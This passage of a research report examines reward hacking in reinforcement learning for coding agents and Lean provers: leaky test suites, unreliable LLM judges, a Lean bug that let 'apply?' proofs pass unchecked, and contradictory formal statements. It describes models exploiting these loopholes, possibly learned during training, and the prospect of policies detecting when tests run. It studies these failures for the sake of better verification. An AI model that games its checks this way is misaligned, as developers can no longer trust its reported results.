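Part of the extra reward may also have gone to correct programs. An audit of all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones confirmed only 48% as wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or inputs that the task didn't allow. In two other model families, the confirmed shares were 45% and 63%.

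The gap of 0.20 points is less reassuring than it sounds, because training raised accuracy on new tasks by only about two points in total. The data can't exclude a loss of 0.74 points, which would be more than a third of that gain. The policies were also too small to be good at deliberate tricks. A stronger policy could learn to detect when a test is running, as some of the patches in Rajan's audit did, and that trick would carry over to other tasks.

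Developers can estimate before training which tasks will reward wrong programs. The study sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The results predicted which tasks would reward false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This method can't predict exploits that the untrained model never writes.

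### Tests and verdicts written by models

Language models can cheaply write many tests to strengthen a weak test suite, but those tests can be wrong. In Rajan's experiment, 65 of 105 model-written tests failed on the reference patch because of mistakes such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicts the documented behaviour. If a developer added such a test to a training task, it could reject every correct patch, and GRPO would then get no signal from the task.

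Running each new test on the reference patch removes these. It doesn't remove tests that both the reference and the wrong patch pass, which are harmless but useless. Rajan also had an LLM judge decide whether each test would stop the exploit it was meant for. Rajan could check 61 of the judge's "yes" verdicts by running the test, and 30 of them were wrong. Among tests that had first been run on the reference patch, 16 of 42 such verdicts were still wrong. In one version of the experiment, the judge reported seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

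Like Plesner and colleagues' unreliable 4B judge, this judge had to predict how code would behave, which is harder than comparing a final answer with a reference. Judges of code seem to do better when the cheating is obvious. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a benchmark on which LLM judges detected unambiguous reward hacking well. Rajan cites an accuracy of only 55.4% for malicious patches written to look like repairs.

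Running the code works better as the final check. In later audits, Rajan kept a new test only if the reference passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B. Rajan still relied on models to judge which patches were wrong.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses a similar method on SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. It turns inputs that expose wrong patches into tests, and keeps a test only if it passes the reference patch and every patch not labelled as a false positive. This yielded 493 tests for 143 tasks. Two of the researchers examined 15 of the patches labelled as false positives. One judged 10 of them to be wrong and the other judged 12, so some correct patches may have been mislabelled.

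A test can also pass on the reference patch and still be too narrow. *SWE-ABS* (2026) first adds tests for code that the patch affects but the old tests never run, then generates plausible wrong patches and writes tests to reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that an inspection of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks found 53 with new tests tied to details of the reference patch, which would reject a valid fix that works differently. After revision, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%, but that figure depends on the revised tests being correct.

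Existing tests also reject some correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them did so. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

### What the Lean kernel certifies

A proof checker doesn't depend on a sample of test inputs. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. If it accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. But this doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches the original problem, or that the surrounding software reported the kernel's result correctly.

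The second of these gaps affected DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained it using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean verified. They released 671B and 7B versions and tested both with Lean 4.9.0.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, confirm that at least three of the claimed proofs relied on a bug in that version. All three use the command "apply?", which searches Lean's library for a theorem that might help. The command is meant for unfinished proofs and fills the gap with a placeholder, so Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. In certain proofs about cardinal numbers, however, a separate error stopped Lean before it sent the theorem to the kernel. Lean then displayed neither the warning nor an error, and the testing software counted the proof as correct.

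One of these proofs concerns an *n* by *n* table of entries that are all 1 or −1, in which any two rows are orthogonal. If the table contains an *a* by *b* block of ones, then *ab* can't exceed *n*. The model's proof rewrites *ab* and *n* as cardinal numbers, then uses "apply?" in place of the entire argument that the first is no larger than the second.

Two of the three proofs are the 7B model's solutions to Putnam competition problems. Ren and colleagues had reported that this model solved 13 Putnam problems that the far larger one did not. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model may have learned the exploit in training, which would help explain this surprising result. That is plausible, because a proof that Lean wrongly passed would have earned the full reward. But nobody has published how often such proofs appeared during training, so it is a guess that the model learned the exploit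 then.

The exploit also worked only on Putnam problems. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which credits DeepSeek's own report with discovering the bug, looked for the exploit on several benchmarks. The 7B model sometimes wrote the same pattern on other problems, but the pattern failed there. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", but three proofs can't support a claim about every loophole.

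Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. *LeanTree* bans the command by default. A more general safeguard is to have Lean list the axioms that the theorem depends on after each proof. If the proof is incomplete, the list should then include its placeholder, or Lean should return an error because the theorem doesn't exist.

New loopholes keep appearing, though. In one task on a 2026 benchmark, Rajan's attacker defined a command that switched off the kernel's check, which got a false Lean proof accepted.

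### Formal statements that say something else

The other gap is in the theorem statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked five collections of Lean problems with programs that look for common mistakes. Many of these mistakes arise because Lean gives every expression a value. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. A theorem that uses subtraction or division without ruling out such cases can therefore mean something different from what it appears to.

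The programs produced 4,833 findings, but most are warnings that a person would have to review. Only 398 come with a formal proof that the statement is false, empty or otherwise unsound. Of these, 199 are cases where DeepSeek's ProverBench states a problem as an axiom, so a prover can "solve" it by citing the axiom. The totals also count several versions of the same collections separately, so they don't give an error rate.

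A subtler mistake is to give a theorem assumptions that nothing can satisfy. One competition problem assumes that an infinite sequence of letters repeats every *N* places and at no shorter interval. The formal version ruled out every interval smaller than *N*, including 0. Every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0 places, so no sequence meets the assumption. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a prover can finish the proof in a few lines without solving the original problem.

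In another case, an AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of an open problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that was mistakenly weaker than the one he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof.

Errors in a formal statement can also make it impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements, after which DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved three of the corrected versions and another prover proved two. Correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores, so the two kinds of error can partly cancel out in a benchmark's average.

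In training, the two kinds of error would not cancel out. An impossible statement gives every attempt a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from it, but a contradictory one rewards the policy for finding the contradiction. The policy could then try that method on every later problem, much like listing the labels of trains. The risk is real because Ren and colleagues included problems that software had translated into Lean, and such translations are a common source of these errors. However, Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined benchmarks and finished provers, so how often this happens in training is unknown.

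Language models can help find flawed statements, but not reliably. On a test set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the translation errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. A person who understands both the mathematics and Lean still has to decide whether a formal statement matches the original problem.
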